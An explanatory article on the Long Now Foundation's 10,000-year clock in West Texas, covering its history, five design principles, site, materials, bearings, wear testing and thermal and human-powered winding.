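# Design Principles of the Long Now Foundation's 10,000-Year Clock

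## The clock in Texas and its five design principles

The 10,000-year clock, or Clock of the Long Now, is a mechanical clock hundreds of feet tall inside a limestone mountain in West Texas. Danny Hillis, an American computer designer, conceived it to make people think further ahead and designed it to keep correct time for ten thousand years. Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, paid for it and owns the mountain. The Long Now Foundation, a non-profit that grew out of Hillis's idea, looked after the project for most of its history.

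The machine has no electronics. A slow pendulum counts the time, and a beam of sunlight corrects the pendulum at solar noon, when the Sun is highest in the sky. *Time in the 10,000-Year Clock* (Hillis, Seaman and colleagues, 2011) describes the mechanism as a digital computer with analog inputs (pendulum swings and sunlight) and analog outputs (a calendar date and a picture of the sky). The clock gets its energy from the temperature difference between day and night on the mountain, and from visitors who wind it by hand.

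The clock is designed to run for ten thousand years because farming began roughly that long ago, and Peter Schwartz, a futurist on the foundation's founding board, wanted it to measure a future as long as civilization's past. Hillis's own complaint was that when he was a child, people talked about what would happen by the year 2000, and thirty years later they were still talking about the same date.

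### The way up the shaft

The site is not yet open to the public and will be hard to reach when it opens. *Danny Hillis answers frequently asked questions about the 10,000-year clock* (February 2024) describes a walk through rattlesnake country, a squeeze between two sheer walls and a climb on hanging chain ladders. A small opening that looks like an old mine is at the base of a 500-foot cliff. A ladder leads down into a natural cave, and a hole at the back leads to a tunnel with two metal doors. The inner door opens only once the outer one has closed, which keeps out dust and animals.

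The tunnel ends at the bottom of a vertical shaft, 500 feet tall and 12 feet wide. A robotic saw built for the job cut a spiral staircase into its wall. After about 100 feet of stairs, the visitor comes to the drive weight, which is the size of a small car and weighs 10,000 pounds. The Long Now Foundation's current page describes it in one place as a stack of stone disks and in another as a bronze egg full of concrete. *The Clock in the Mountain*, a 2011 piece in The Technium by foundation board member Kevin Kelly, already mentions the stone disks, so the egg is probably the later design.

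Two or three people lift the weight by pushing round a capstan above it, like the one that raises a ship's anchor. The next part is a set of 20 Geneva wheels, slotted wheels that turn continuous rotation into separate steps. Each wheel is about 8 feet across and weighs about 1,000 pounds. Together they set the order in which ten bells ring, from more than 3.5 million possible orders. The bells ring at noon if someone has wound them.

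In the main chamber the visitor reaches the clock's face, which is about 8 feet wide. Its dials show the time at which the last visitor left them. Turning a second, lighter wheel moves them forward until they reach the present and stop. The pendulum, six feet of titanium with a ten-second cycle, hangs nearby behind quartz glass. Thirty cycles make one "tick", the five-minute unit the clock uses for its internal calculations. The stairs continue to the summit, where sunlight enters through a sapphire-glass cupola.

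### From idea to machine

Sources disagree on when the idea began. A 2009 copy of Wikipedia's *Clock of the Long Now* dates it to 1986. Bezos says on his website, 10,000 Year Clock, that Hillis has been working on the clock since 1989. Smith (2000), in *Software Development Magazine*, gives 1993, and Kelly gives 1995. Hillis says in *The 10,000-year clock*, a 2016 oral-history recording, that he had talked about the idea earlier but first wrote it down for an essay in *Wired*, published in 1995. But the Long Now Foundation's 1998 account, *The Clock and Library Projects*, quotes a written proposal by Hillis that it dates to 1993. If that date is right, he had the idea by 1993 at the latest, and any earlier date rests on recollection.

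The chronology after that is firmer and comes mostly from the Long Now Foundation's *The 10,000 Year Clock* and the dated updates on the foundation's current page.

- 1995: Hillis (1995), in *The Millennium Clock*, describes a clock that ticks once a year, with a hand for the centuries and a cuckoo that comes out every thousand years.
- 1996: Hillis, Stewart Brand (creator of the *Whole Earth Catalog*) and a group of friends set up the Long Now Foundation.
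- 1997: Hillis presents a mechanical binary computer for the clock at a design meeting. Alexander Rose becomes the foundation's first employee and goes on to manage the clock project.
- 31 December 1999: An eight-foot prototype starts running and strikes twice for the new year. It now stands in the Science Museum in London.
- 2005: The foundation finishes a prototype orrery, a mechanical model of the planets' motions. At about the same time Hillis and Bezos start planning a full-size clock in Texas.
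- 2011: Contractors bore the 500-foot shaft.
- 2018: With the digging over, the builders assemble the first large parts underground.
- 2025: Noon sunlight synchronizes the clock for the first time, on the summer solstice.
- 2026: Hillis hands the clock over to Bezos, whose team is to finish it.

The foundation never spent its own money on building clocks. Jacqui Safra, a friend of Hillis, paid for the 1999 prototype, and Nathan Myhrvold, formerly of Microsoft, paid for the orrery. Bezos made his offer by telephone and, according to Hillis in Web of Stories' *Jeff Bezos funds the Clock Project*, used the same call to recruit him for a new space company, Blue Origin.

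The clock's cost proved hard to estimate. In 2000, Smith reported an estimate of $20 million for a clock about 60 feet high, which was then planned for Nevada. Tweney (2011) reported in *How to Make a Clock Run for 10,000 Years* that Bezos had budgeted $42 million for the Texas clock and already expected to exceed that. Hillis wrote in 2024 that the underground space had cost more than the clock itself, and that he still had no final figure.

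### The principles and their rules

Hillis settled early on five principles: longevity, maintainability, transparency, evolvability and scalability. The Long Now Foundation had them on its website by about 1999, each with a one-sentence definition. Below them was a list of short practical rules, several of which need some interpretation.

Longevity meant that people could reasonably count on the clock to show the right time for ten millennia, "with occasional maintenance". Nine rules served this aim. "Go slow" and "avoid sliding friction" are about wear, and the second rule mentions gears, whose teeth rub as they mesh. "Avoid ticking" is probably about wear too. In an ordinary clock, the pendulum releases the works one step at a time through an escapement, and each release causes a small impact. Over ten thousand years, a clock that ticks once a year, as in Hillis's original idea, would have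 ten thousand of these impacts, while a pendulum with a ten-second cycle would go through about 32 billion cycles.

The remaining longevity rules concern the clock's surroundings: stay clean, stay dry, expect bad weather, expect earthquakes, expect non-malicious human interaction, and don't tempt thieves. Non-malicious interaction includes accidental damage. For example, Rose told Heaney in *Interview with Alexander Rose of the Long Now Foundation* that people tend to wind a clock too fast or too far.

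Maintainability meant that people should be able to maintain the clock with Bronze Age technology, the foundation's shorthand for simple tools and skills. Transparency meant that someone should be able to work out how the clock operates by looking at it closely. Hillis gave the two principles a single set of rules, presumably because a stranger who can't understand a machine can't repair it. Rose explained to Heaney that the designers had to imagine the clock being found after a long period of neglect by people whose technology was far above or far below today's. This ruled out electronics, because a person who finds an electronic clock with a blank screen may not recognize it as a clock.

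Half of the shared rules help a repairer directly: use familiar materials, make spare parts easy to build, and include the manual. The others are to allow inspection, rehearse motions, and expect restarts. "Expect restarts" assumes that the clock will stop at some point, perhaps for centuries, and that whoever restarts it will have no other clock to set it by. The San Jose Mercury News' *Creating the Clock of the Long Now* (2002) gives the intended remedy as resetting the clock from the stars. "Rehearse motions" is the most obscure rule. It may mean that parts which move only once a century should be free to move more often, so that they don't seize up and an observer can see what they do.

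Evolvability meant that people should be able to improve the clock over time. Scalability meant that the same design should work at any size from a table-top model to a monument. These two principles also shared their rules: make all parts similar in size, separate functions, and provide simple interfaces. If the calendar and the pendulum are separate units with one simple connection between them, a later builder can replace the calendar without changing the pendulum. Parts of similar size presumably help with scaling, because no part is then too tiny to make in a small model or too big to lift in a large one.

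### What the foundation changed

The current list has the same five names, but the descriptions under them have changed. The foundation doesn't explain the changes on the page, but most of them bring the list closer to the machine Hillis ended up building.

The longevity principle no longer includes the phrase "with occasional maintenance". It now states that clocks of this kind should display the correct time for the next 10,000 years. Maintenance is covered by the maintainability principle, which requires "little maintenance, using bronze-age technology". This fits the Texas clock, which Hillis and colleagues designed to run for as long as ten millennia between human visits, and which Hillis says has no scheduled maintenance. The change also makes the longevity principle harder to meet, because it no longer allows for a caretaker.

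The Texas clock fails a literal reading of that test for most of its life, because its face shows an old time until somebody winds it. Hillis designed it this way because he wanted people to wind the clock but also wanted it to survive without them. In Web of Stories' *The Clock of the Long Now*, he calls realizing that the mechanism could keep the time without displaying it a big breakthrough. A fairer reading of longevity is therefore that the clock should always keep the correct time and display it on request.

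The list no longer includes "avoid ticking", and "avoid sliding friction (gears)" has become "minimize sliding friction". Both changes suit a clock with a ten-second pendulum and many gears. The 1999 prototype followed the old rules more closely. Its torsional pendulum beat only twice a minute, and instead of gear trains it used Hillis's serial bit adder, a mechanical device that adds a fixed binary number at each turn.

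The foundation has also given each principle its own rules. Those on familiar materials, parts that are easy to build and the manual are now under maintainability, and those on inspection, rehearsed motions and restarts are under transparency. Evolvability covers separate functions and simple interfaces, and scalability has only the rule about parts of similar size. The foundation now writes "10,000-year clocks" in the plural because it is looking for a less remote site for another one.

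### Four jobs for any clock

Hillis split the clock into the four jobs that every clock has to do and applied the principles to each job separately. The jobs are to get power, find a source of time, convert that source into useful units, and display the result. The early web page illustrates the split with a water clock and an atomic clock, and the table adds the Texas clock.

| Job | Water clock | Atomic clock | Texas clock |
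|---|---|---|---|
| Power | A person supplies the raised water | Electricity | Day-to-night temperature change, and winding by visitors |
| Time source | Rate of flow | Oscillation of cesium atoms | Pendulum, with corrections from the noon Sun |
| Conversion | Lever | Electronic frequency divider | Gears and cams |
| Display | Pointer or gong | Digits or radio signal | Dials, calendar, orrery and bells |

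The lever in the water clock includes an adjustment for the equation of time, the difference between sundial time and evenly running clock time, which reaches about a quarter of an hour either way over a year. The Texas clock must make the same adjustment, using a cam (a shaped part that pushes a follower in and out as it turns). Without it, the solar synchronizer, which uses noon sunlight to correct the clock, would compare sundial noon with clock noon as if they were the same.

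For each job, Hillis listed the candidates he could think of and wrote a verdict of a few words beside most of them. He listed 12 for power and 22 for the time source. Often the verdict is just the name of a principle the candidate fails: atomic power has poor maintainability and transparency, and geothermal power has poor scalability. Others fail on performance, and nearly half of the time sources are marked "inaccurate". The method is quick and rather rough. It does not weigh one principle against another or give any numbers. But judging each job separately let him reject solar cells as a power source and still keep the Sun as a time source, which would have been hard to see if he had compared whole clocks.

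### Where the principles conflict

A part durable enough for the clock may be impossible for a later repairer to remake. All the clock's wheels turn on ceramic bearings of a type that, according to Tweney, aerospace engineers developed for satellites, because oil evaporates in space. The bearings need no lubricant and keep different metals from touching and corroding each other, so they are close to ideal for longevity, but no Bronze Age workshop could produce one. This tension dates from the start of the project. In *The Clock of the Long Now*, Brand (1998) says that people could build or repair the clock with Bronze Age technology, but later in the same interview he lists the prototype's materials as Monel, Invar, tungsten carbide and synthetic sapphire. Rose's answer is to make the parts large, since larger parts tolerate a looser fit and a repairer could cast them in sand. That answer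 is good for gears but weaker for the ceramic bearings, whose main advantage is their material.

Access causes a different conflict, because visitors who can reach the clock's parts can also damage them. Rose described the prototype to Smith as a "skeleton clock", with no case or covers, so that users could get at all the key parts. The foundation now calls the effects of human visitors the biggest problem the clock will face. As a compromise, the designers of the Texas clock enclosed its most delicate parts, the pendulum and escapement, in quartz so that people can watch them without touching them. The long walk to the clock is a cruder compromise, since it keeps away most of the people who might damage the clock but also most of those who might notice a fault.

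## Choosing the site and materials

Unlike a monument, which only has to stay mostly standing, a clock has to keep moving. It can fail with every part in good condition because two parts have stuck together or grit has got into a bearing. Corrosion, frost and dust are much worse in some places than in others, so the designers had to choose a good site, and then materials suited to the damage that even a good site allows.

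### Why the location matters so much

Hillis spent years searching Bezos's ranch for the right place. He says in Web of Stories that he needed a south-facing cliff and good rock to build in, and that for a long time he couldn't find both together. The ridge he chose is dolomitic limestone, which is hard and rich in magnesium.

The Long Now Foundation argues that for longevity "the environment is often more important than material". It notes that wooden staves, papyrus and leather sandals have survived for 5,000 years in the right conditions, while modern metal can corrode within a few years in salt and rain. The main reason is water. Fungi and bacteria need it to digest wood and leather, and steel needs a thin film of it to rust at ordinary temperatures.

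Nearly all sandals from 5,000 years ago have rotted, so the few that remain show that leather can last that long in a dry place, not that it usually does. They also carried no load during that time, as the parts of a machine must. The Long Now Foundation's blog post *how long can wood last* describes a closer parallel at Ely Cathedral in England, where wooden beams about 700 years old still hold up the 170-foot lantern tower. The post attributes their survival to a dry environment and "institutional continuity", meaning that there was always somebody to look after the roof. The clock can also be kept dry, but Hillis designed it not to depend on caretakers.

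The clock needs both a dry site and a metal that resists corrosion better than ordinary carbon steel. Even in a dry indoor space, carbon steel can lose up to about a thousandth of a millimeter a year. At that rate it would lose a centimeter over ten thousand years, enough to ruin a gear, although rusting tends to slow down as the rust builds up.

### Steady temperature, frost and damp

In *Looking into the face humanity's future*, O'Connell (2018) quotes Rose's view that "the only things that last for this timescale are underground". Stonehenge and the pyramids have survived above ground, but they are only about half as old as the clock is meant to become.

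One advantage of being underground is a steady temperature. Daily temperature swings disappear within the first few feet of rock. Seasonal swings go deeper, but in limestone they shrink by a factor of about 2.7 for every ten feet or so, and less than 1% of the swing remains at 50 feet. The clock's shaft can therefore stay at 55°F (13°C) all year.

At that temperature there is no frost damage. Water expands by about 9% when it freezes, so ice in a crack pushes the sides apart. When the ice melts, more water can get in, and the next frost widens the crack further. The rock around the clock would have to cool by 23 degrees Fahrenheit before this could start. *Constructing the Clock of the Long Now*, an article in the Australian engineering magazine Create, adds that a steady temperature limits the stresses caused by parts expanding and contracting.

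Dryness is less certain, because warm air can leave water in a cool underground space even inside a desert mountain. Dew forms on rock and metal at 55 degrees Fahrenheit when the air's dew point is above that temperature, as it sometimes is in West Texas in late summer. The pair of doors at the entrance should therefore help keep out damp air as well as dust, if visitors keep closing them.

The rock at the site has been wet in the past. Hillis had marked a spot on the mountainside where he wanted the contractors to blast 40 feet in and build an artificial cave. At 40 feet they broke into a natural cave full of stalactites and stalagmites, which Hillis took as a sign that they were in the right place. Stalactites grow where water seeps through limestone, dissolves some of it and deposits it on a cave ceiling. West Texas was wetter during the last ice age, which ended a little more than ten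 thousand years ago, and a comparable change in the next ten thousand years could bring water back into the rock.

A few parts of the clock get no protection from the shaft. The cupola on the summit is exposed to weather that Hillis has seen change from baking heat to a dust storm, lightning and freezing sleet within hours.

### Earthquakes

Tweney lists seismic stability as one of the ridge's advantages, and The American Scholar's *big time* calls the whole mountain range seismically stable, but neither gives evidence. Yet the strongest earthquake known in Texas, of about magnitude 6, struck near the town of Valentine in 1931, roughly 60 miles south of the site. Earthquakes have also recently become more frequent in the oilfields to the east, where companies pump wastewater deep underground, and one in 2022 reached magnitude 5.4.

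If an earthquake like the one in 1931 happens once a century, which is a guess from a single case, the clock will have to survive about a hundred of them. Being deep in solid rock gives it some protection, because shaking is usually weaker there than at the surface. Still, the foundation's rule to "expect earthquakes" seems a better guide than the descriptions of the site.

### Materials part by part

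Physics Today's *Time for the future* (2012) puts the clock's part count at roughly 10,000. Nearly all of the important parts are made of a few materials.

| Material | Main uses | Failure it answers | What the choice rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 316 stainless steel | Large gears, Geneva wheels | Rust, and pitting by salt | About a century of use elsewhere |
| Titanium | Pendulum, escapement, small pinions | Corrosion | Several decades of use elsewhere |
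| Engineered ceramic | Bearings | Wear without oil, seizing, galvanic corrosion | Tests for this clock |
| Quartz | Case around the pendulum, large lens | Dust, drafts, clouding | Known properties and judgement |
| Synthetic sapphire | Cupola window | Scratching by windblown dust | Known properties and judgement |

Stainless steel resists rust because its chromium reacts with oxygen to form an oxide film a few millionths of a millimeter thick, which grows back if scratched. Salt is the main threat, since it can break through the film at one point and start a deep pit there. The 316 grade, a marine steel, also contains 2–3% molybdenum, which makes pitting less likely. Hillis and colleagues presumably mean this alloy when they list "high-molybdenum stainless steel". Pitting resistance is useful even in the desert because wind carries dust from the salt flats in the basin below the mountains.

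Because its parts are large, the clock can also withstand some rust on its steel. According to The Technium, its tolerances are in fractions of an inch, not thousandths, so a film of rust won't affect the timekeeping. The same film would probably stop a wristwatch.

Like 316 steel, titanium forms a protective oxide film, but it resists salt even better and is a little over half as heavy. The builders used it for the escapement and the smaller pinions that mesh with the big steel gears. Both metals have scrap value, which could attract thieves.

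Metallurgists developed stainless steel shortly before the First World War, and industrial production of titanium began in the 1940s, so experience with the two metals covers only about 1% of the clock's intended life. Bronze, stone and fired clay have been used for much longer, but they would have made the machine weaker or much bulkier.

The transparent parts face different kinds of damage. The quartz around the pendulum and escapement keeps out dust, moving air, small animals and visitors' hands. In Web of Stories' *A bell at a tenth of the cost of a normal bell*, Hillis also describes a quartz lens, "probably the world's largest", which focuses the noon sunlight. Inside the mountain, quartz only has to stay clean and unbroken, but a quartz window on the summit would slowly lose its polish because desert dust contains a lot of quartz, which is as hard as the window. The cupola has sapphire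 instead, probably because sapphire, a crystal of aluminum oxide, is nearly twice as hard as quartz. Hillis told Physics Today that making windows that would stay transparent was one of the project's materials problems. Sapphire's hardness is a good reason to expect success, but nobody has experience with sapphire windows over anything close to ten thousand years of sandstorms.

The drive weight's material is the easiest to choose, since the weight only has to be heavy and stay in one piece. Strength needed more attention in the moving parts. Jascha Little, the project's chief clock engineer, told O'Connell that he checked the heavy pieces with finite element analysis, in which software divides a part into many small elements and calculates the stress in each. The analysis shows whether a new part can carry its load, but it doesn't by itself predict how corrosion will affect the part.

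### When two metals touch

The foundation says it keeps the clock's metals apart because different metals can corrode each other and metals in contact for very long periods can fuse.

Galvanic corrosion works like a battery. It occurs when two different metals touch and a film of water containing some salt covers both. Atoms of the more reactive metal enter the water as charged particles and leave electrons behind. The electrons flow through the point of contact into the less reactive metal, where they react with oxygen and water. This keeps the reaction going, so the more reactive metal dissolves faster than it would alone. The current stops if the water is removed or the metals no longer touch.

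A dry shaft removes the water required for galvanic corrosion, and ceramic bearings prevent much of the electrical contact between metals because ceramic doesn't conduct electricity. But Tweney describes titanium rollers that mesh directly with the teeth of the eight-foot steel wheels, so those two metals do touch. The risk there is probably small because titanium and 316 steel differ little in reactivity while their oxide films are intact, but this protection depends on the alloys and on dry air.

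The worry about fusing is harder to support. Create identifies it as cold welding, in which two pieces of metal join without heat, and says it happens "after extended contact". But cold welding depends mainly on how clean the surfaces are, not on time. If two perfectly clean metal surfaces touch, their atoms can bond as they do inside a single piece. In air, surfaces are almost never that clean. Oxygen covers fresh steel or titanium within a fraction of a second, and the oxide film keeps the two pieces of metal from touching. In a vacuum, a film that rubs off doesn't grow back, which is why cold welding is mainly a problem for spacecraft.

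Clean gold surfaces can stick together even in air, because gold forms no oxide film. Galling is more relevant to the clock. It happens when metal parts slide under heavy pressure, scrape off each other's oxide films and weld at small points before new films can form. Stainless steel and titanium are especially prone to it. Because galling needs movement and pressure, the heavily loaded gear teeth are more at risk than a dial that turns once in a thousand years.

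Atoms can also move across the boundary between two metals and join them. Engineers use this process, called diffusion bonding, to make permanent joints, but they usually heat the metal to more than half its melting temperature, measured from absolute zero. At 55 degrees Fahrenheit, 316 steel is at about 17% of its melting temperature, and the process is so slow that it should have no effect even over ten thousand years.

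A slow steel joint is more likely to seize through corrosion than through its metals fusing. Stainless steel needs oxygen to repair its protective film, and in a tight gap full of stale, salty water the oxygen runs out. The steel then corrodes inside the gap, and because rust takes up more room than the metal it came from, it can jam the joint. The result would look just like two metals that had fused. *Long Clock, Big Gear*, a short notice about the first finished Geneva wheel, gives a similar reason for using ceramic bearings. The builders had temporarily fitted the wheel with custom roller bearings and planned to replace them with ceramic ones, because slow contact between metals would corrode over the centuries. Ceramic bearings are a sensible precaution against both corrosion and fusing.

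### Bearings without oil

Most machines separate their metal surfaces with oil or grease, but these lubricants fail over long periods. The lighter parts of the oil evaporate, and the rest reacts with oxygen and thickens into gum. Dust also sticks to the oil, forming an abrasive paste. Clockmakers therefore clean and re-oil a clock every few years, and without this maintenance an oiled bearing would eventually be in worse condition than one that had never been oiled.

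The harm dust does depends on what is in it. Concrete Openings' *CSDA Contractor Readies West Texas Mountain for 10,000-Year Clock*, an account from the stone-cutting trade, describes workers grinding the floors to expose the natural limestone. Limestone is soft, so the dust visitors' boots raise from it should do little damage. But desert dust contains quartz, which is several times harder than stainless steel and will scratch it. Because the clock has no oil, less of this dust will stick, but some will settle, and Hillis accepts that parts may eventually need cleaning.

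Sources disagree on what the bearings are made of. Tweney's 2011 article in *Wired* gives "zirconium nitride". In New Equipment Digest's *Biding Time*, Jason Flanzbaum, the president of Boca Bearings, describes them as "Zirconia Oxide Full Ceramic Radial Bearings". Flanzbaum is the better source because his company supplied the bearings. Zirconia, or zirconium oxide, is a common bearing material, while zirconium nitride is better known as a gold-colored coating for tools. The *Wired* article may have combined the names of zirconium oxide and silicon nitride, the other common bearing ceramic, or the builders may have changed materials after 2011.

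Zirconia suits the clock well. It doesn't rust or conduct electricity. Its one big weakness in dry bearings is that it conducts heat poorly, so a fast bearing can overheat and crack, but the clock's wheels turn far too slowly for that. Bearings of this kind have also become cheap. Rose says in NOVA Next's *This $42 Million-Dollar Timekeeping Device Runs for 10 Millennia* that they used to cost about $15,000 each and are now in rollerblades and fidget spinners.

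The foundation slightly oversells the ceramics in the clock's bearings. It describes engineered ceramics as potentially "diamond hard", but diamond is several times harder than zirconia, which is only a little harder than the quartz in the dust. It also points to shards of clay pots more than 17,000 years old, which show that fired clay resists chemical decay but also that it breaks. Ceramics crack under sudden loads that would only dent steel, and because the region has earthquakes, cracking is probably the most likely way for the bearings to fail.

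A smaller doubt is whether the clock's bearings contain plastic. A bearing sold as "full ceramic" usually has ceramic balls and ceramic rings for them to run between, but the cage, the ring that keeps the balls apart, is often plastic. Some bearings have no cage. If the clock's bearings have plastic cages, the cages are likely to fail long before the ceramic does.

### The case for going slow

Hillis gave Tweney his recipe for a long life as good materials, really big parts and slow movement. A standard formula for sliding wear, Archard's equation, makes it easier to see how these work together:

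V = k × F × s / H

V is the volume of material that wears away, F is the force pressing the surfaces together, s is the total distance they slide, and H is the hardness of the softer surface. The number k comes from experiments and depends on the materials and any lubricant or grit between them. Good materials have a high H and a low k. Losing the same volume can change a big part's shape less, but big parts also tend to be heavier, which raises F.

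Speed doesn't appear in the equation. A slow clock wears less than a fast one because its parts move fewer times over ten thousand years, and so slide a shorter total distance. Ten thousand years contain about 3.16 × 10¹¹ seconds, and dividing that by the time each movement takes gives the total number of movements, shown below.

| Movement | Time for each | Number in 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|
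| Cycle of a two-second pendulum, as in a grandfather clock | 2 seconds | 160 billion |
| Cycle of the Texas clock's pendulum | 10 seconds | 32 billion |
| Tick of the Texas clock | 5 minutes | 1.05 billion |
| One turn a day | 1 day | 3.65 million |

The ten-second pendulum makes a fifth as many cycles as a two-second one. If each cycle did the same damage, the escapement would take five times as long to wear out. (NOVA Next gives the period as about seven seconds, which would mean 45 billion cycles, but Hillis and colleagues give ten.)

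Even 32 billion cycles is more than any ordinary pendulum clock has completed. A two-second pendulum that had swung without a break since Christiaan Huygens invented the pendulum clock in 1656 would have made about 5.8 billion cycles, less than a fifth of what the Texas clock needs. A real clock of that age would also have had many repairs. The history of clockmaking is therefore little help in judging whether the pendulum and escapement can last.

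The five-minute tick probably reduces wear more than the slow pendulum does. Most of the mechanism doesn't need to move with every swing, so Hillis made it advance only once every 30 cycles, and it wears less as a result. The calendar and dials wait for a visitor to wind them, but this doesn't reduce their wear in the same way, because winding moves them through all the movement they missed.

Slow parts, however, can seize. Moving every few seconds keeps a part's joints free and pushes dust out of the way. Corrosion and dirt can build up for a hundred years on a part that moves once a century, and the clock then has only a small force to break it loose. The foundation counts this among its main worries, and again uses ceramic bearings to address it. The rule about rehearsed motions should also help, if it does mean that people can move the slow parts ahead of time.

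### What the builders could test

Another advantage of slow movement is that a test machine can run much faster than the clock. Hillis says that some of the team built equipment that ran the clock's mechanisms through 10,000 years of cycles. Flanzbaum puts the figure for the bearings at 350 million cycles without lubrication, which equals one turn every 15 minutes for 10,000 years. The test covers the clock's whole life nearly a hundred times over for a wheel that turns once a day, but would cover only a third of it for a wheel that turned once every tick. At 1,000 turns a minute, such a test takes about eight months.

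Flanzbaum also says that only full ceramic bearings stayed within tolerance during the tests. This is the strongest evidence for any of the clock's materials, because it compares alternatives under conditions meant to imitate those in the clock. But it comes from the company that sells the bearings, and Flanzbaum gives no loads or measurements of wear.

Flexures, thin pieces of metal that bend instead of turning on a bearing, are a harder case. They have no sliding surfaces to wear out, but repeated bending can start a tiny crack that grows until the metal breaks. Hillis told Physics Today that the clock's flexures must be able to bend a billion times. That is close to the number of ticks in ten thousand years, so he probably meant parts that move once per tick. Standard fatigue tests often stop at around ten million cycles, a hundredth of what he requires. A machine that bends a strip 30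 times a second would take about a year to reach a billion. It would take 33 years to test a part that bends with every swing of the pendulum.

Fast machines can imitate long-term wear and fatigue fairly well, because both depend mostly on the number of cycles. None of these tests can speed up corrosion, settling dust or slow chemical change, which depend on elapsed time. A bearing that has made 350 million turns in eight months has undergone only eight months of these processes.

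Most zirconia bearings contain a small amount of yttrium oxide, which holds the ceramic in a tough crystal form. Moisture slowly changes the surface into a different form that takes up more space, which roughens it and causes fine cracks. The change is fastest at a few hundred degrees and very slow at 55 degrees Fahrenheit, but ten thousand years may be long enough for it to matter, especially if the shaft turns out to be damp. Makers of medical implants, who use similar zirconia, test for this change by keeping samples in hot steam for several hours to simulate years inside the body. The clock's bearings would need longer in the steam, probably days or weeks, which is still much shorter than the test they have already passed.

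## Powering the clock through centuries without visitors

The clock's pendulum loses a little energy to air resistance and friction with every swing, and something has to replace that energy for ten thousand years. Hillis wanted visitors to supply it, but he couldn't count on them always coming.

### Twelve ways to power a clock

The table gives all twelve power sources from the Long Now Foundation's early web page, with Hillis's comments and the likely reasoning behind them.

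| Power source | Hillis's comment | Likely reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic | Poor maintainability and transparency | Simple tools can't make the fuel, and an observer can't see how it works |
| Chemical | Poor scalability | The chemicals run out, and a bigger clock needs far more of them |
| Solar electric | Poor maintainability | Replacing a worn-out cell takes a semiconductor factory |
| Pre-stored potential energy | Poor scalability | A small model can't store enough |
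| Water flow | Exposure to water | Water brings rust and silt |
| Wind | Exposure to weather | The moving parts have to be outdoors |
| Geothermal | Poor scalability | It needs hot rock, so no table-top version is possible |
| Tidal gravitational changes | Poor scalability | The forces are tiny on anything smaller than a sea |
| Temperature change | (none) | |
| Pressure change | Need for bellows or seal | Seals leak |
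| Seismic and plate tectonic | Poor scalability | It needs a piece of moving crust |
| Human winding | Fosters responsibility | People look after what depends on them |

Five of the twelve possible power sources fail on scalability, because Hillis wanted the same design to work both as a giant clock and on a table top. One of the five is pre-stored potential energy, which means lifting a weight once and letting it sink for ten thousand years. In a model one-tenth the size, the weight is one-thousandth as heavy and falls one-tenth as far, so it stores one ten-thousandth of the energy, but friction doesn't shrink nearly as much.

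Batteries also don't last nearly long enough. According to Hackaday (2019), a website for electronics hobbyists, nuclear batteries can last a century or more, and a single battery at the University of Oxford has kept some bells ringing for nearly 200 years. Even that exceptional case covers only 2% of the time the clock needs.

Hillis called human winding his "current favorite" way to power the clock because it suited the clock's goals, but said temperature change was also viable.

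### Why Hillis wanted people to wind it

Hillis first planned for the clock to wind itself. Times Higher Education quotes his 1993 proposal for a clock "powered by seasonal temperature changes". *Clock of Ages* (Levy, 1999) describes another early scheme, in which a metal rod would drive the clock by expanding in the day and shrinking at night. By late 1998 he had given up automatic winding and planned a clock that people would have to wind every year.

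He made this change to keep people involved with the clock, not for technical reasons. Roberts (1998), in *The Magic Clock*, quotes him as saying that automatic winding would have been "very easy", but that "institutions don't survive without people". He told Levy, "If it goes on without people, people won't care about it so much." The clock would also need cleaning and perhaps repairs. A yearly duty would keep together a group of people who could do that work, while a self-winding clock might have nobody nearby when something broke.

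One missed year would stop the clock. If each year's winding had a 99.9% chance of happening, independently of the others, the chance of 10,000 windings in a row would be about 1 in 22,000. According to the Science Museum's blog, the 1999 prototype is driven by two falling weights that need winding every few days. Kelly, in *Clock in the Mountain*, found it "somewhat worrisome" that there had been times when nobody had wound it. A remote community could surely forget too, since this happened at a museum with a permanent staff.

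Hillis had allowed for stoppages. He told Gibbs, in *A Clock for All Time*, that people could work out how to restart the clock after "100-odd years" because they could inspect its mechanism. But keeping the clock running is better than restarting it, because a stopped clock loses the date.

Hillis told Web of Stories that power was probably the project's most interesting design problem. He solved it in the Texas clock by using temperature changes to power the timekeeping and having visitors power nearly everything they see and hear.

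### How day and night wind the clock

The thermal winder runs on air that expands as it warms. NOVA Next describes two air tanks, one near the mountain's surface and one in the cool interior. Air flows from the upper tank to the lower one as the upper tank heats up during the day, then flows back as it cools at night. The surface temperature changes by a few tens of degrees each day, and the moving air lifts the drive weight. Physics Today mentions stainless-steel bellows just below ground that expand and contract, which may turn the air's movement into a mechanical push. Long metal rods carry the motion down into the clock, according to Kelly.

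Air has an advantage over the metal rod of the early scheme because it expands much more when it warms. A 20°C rise lengthens a 10-meter steel rod by only about 3 millimeters but expands air by about 7%. The rod pushes very hard, but the mechanism has to magnify its small movement many times.

A fairly small tank should be enough. If a sealed cubic meter of air at sea-level pressure warms by 20°C, it can do roughly 250 joules of useful work as it expands. (Lifting a small apple one meter takes about one joule.) The timekeeping probably uses 5 to 30 joules a day, judging by the energy budget below, so the winder could waste most of this work and still supply enough energy.

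Some accounts give a different source of heat. According to the Long Now Foundation's current page, sunlight entering the mountain heats a chamber of air and moves a graphite cylinder, which both winds the clock and signals noon. The watch magazine Europa Star (2024) repeats this in *The 10,000-year clock*. A beam of sunlight requires a clear sky, but Hillis and colleagues state that the power system does not depend on sunny days, only on the temperature difference between day and night. Perhaps the sunlit chamber does some of the winding and the tanks do the rest, or the shorter descriptions may have merged two devices. The foundation's page also mentions a partly buried cylinder visible on the summit beside the cupola, which may well be the upper tank.

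Whichever version is right, the winder needs a sealed volume of air. Hillis had counted the "need for bellows or seal" against pressure change as a power source. A small leak could disable the thermal winder, and a repairer with Bronze Age tools would have trouble making a new steel bellows. The capstan is therefore a valuable backup as well as a way of involving visitors.

### From the weight to the pendulum and bells

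The thermal winder and the capstan both lift the 10,000-pound drive weight, which hangs from a three-sided toothed bar called a rack. As the weight sinks, the rack turns titanium rollers, which drive three eight-foot steel wheels. The builders tested about 20 feet of the rack in a workshop in 2012 and planned a final length of more than 75 feet.

Energy from the large wheels can go two ways. Some reaches the escapement, which gives the pendulum a small push to replace the energy it has lost. The rest can drive the Geneva wheels that set the order of the bells, and then the bells themselves. A governor, a spinning device that limits speed, keeps the weight from dropping too fast while the bells ring. The governor hardly moves at other times.

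Ringing takes far more energy than ticking, and unrestricted ringing could use up the reserve. The bells ring only on days when the weight is fully wound, so presumably they use only the top part of its travel and leave the rest for the pendulum.

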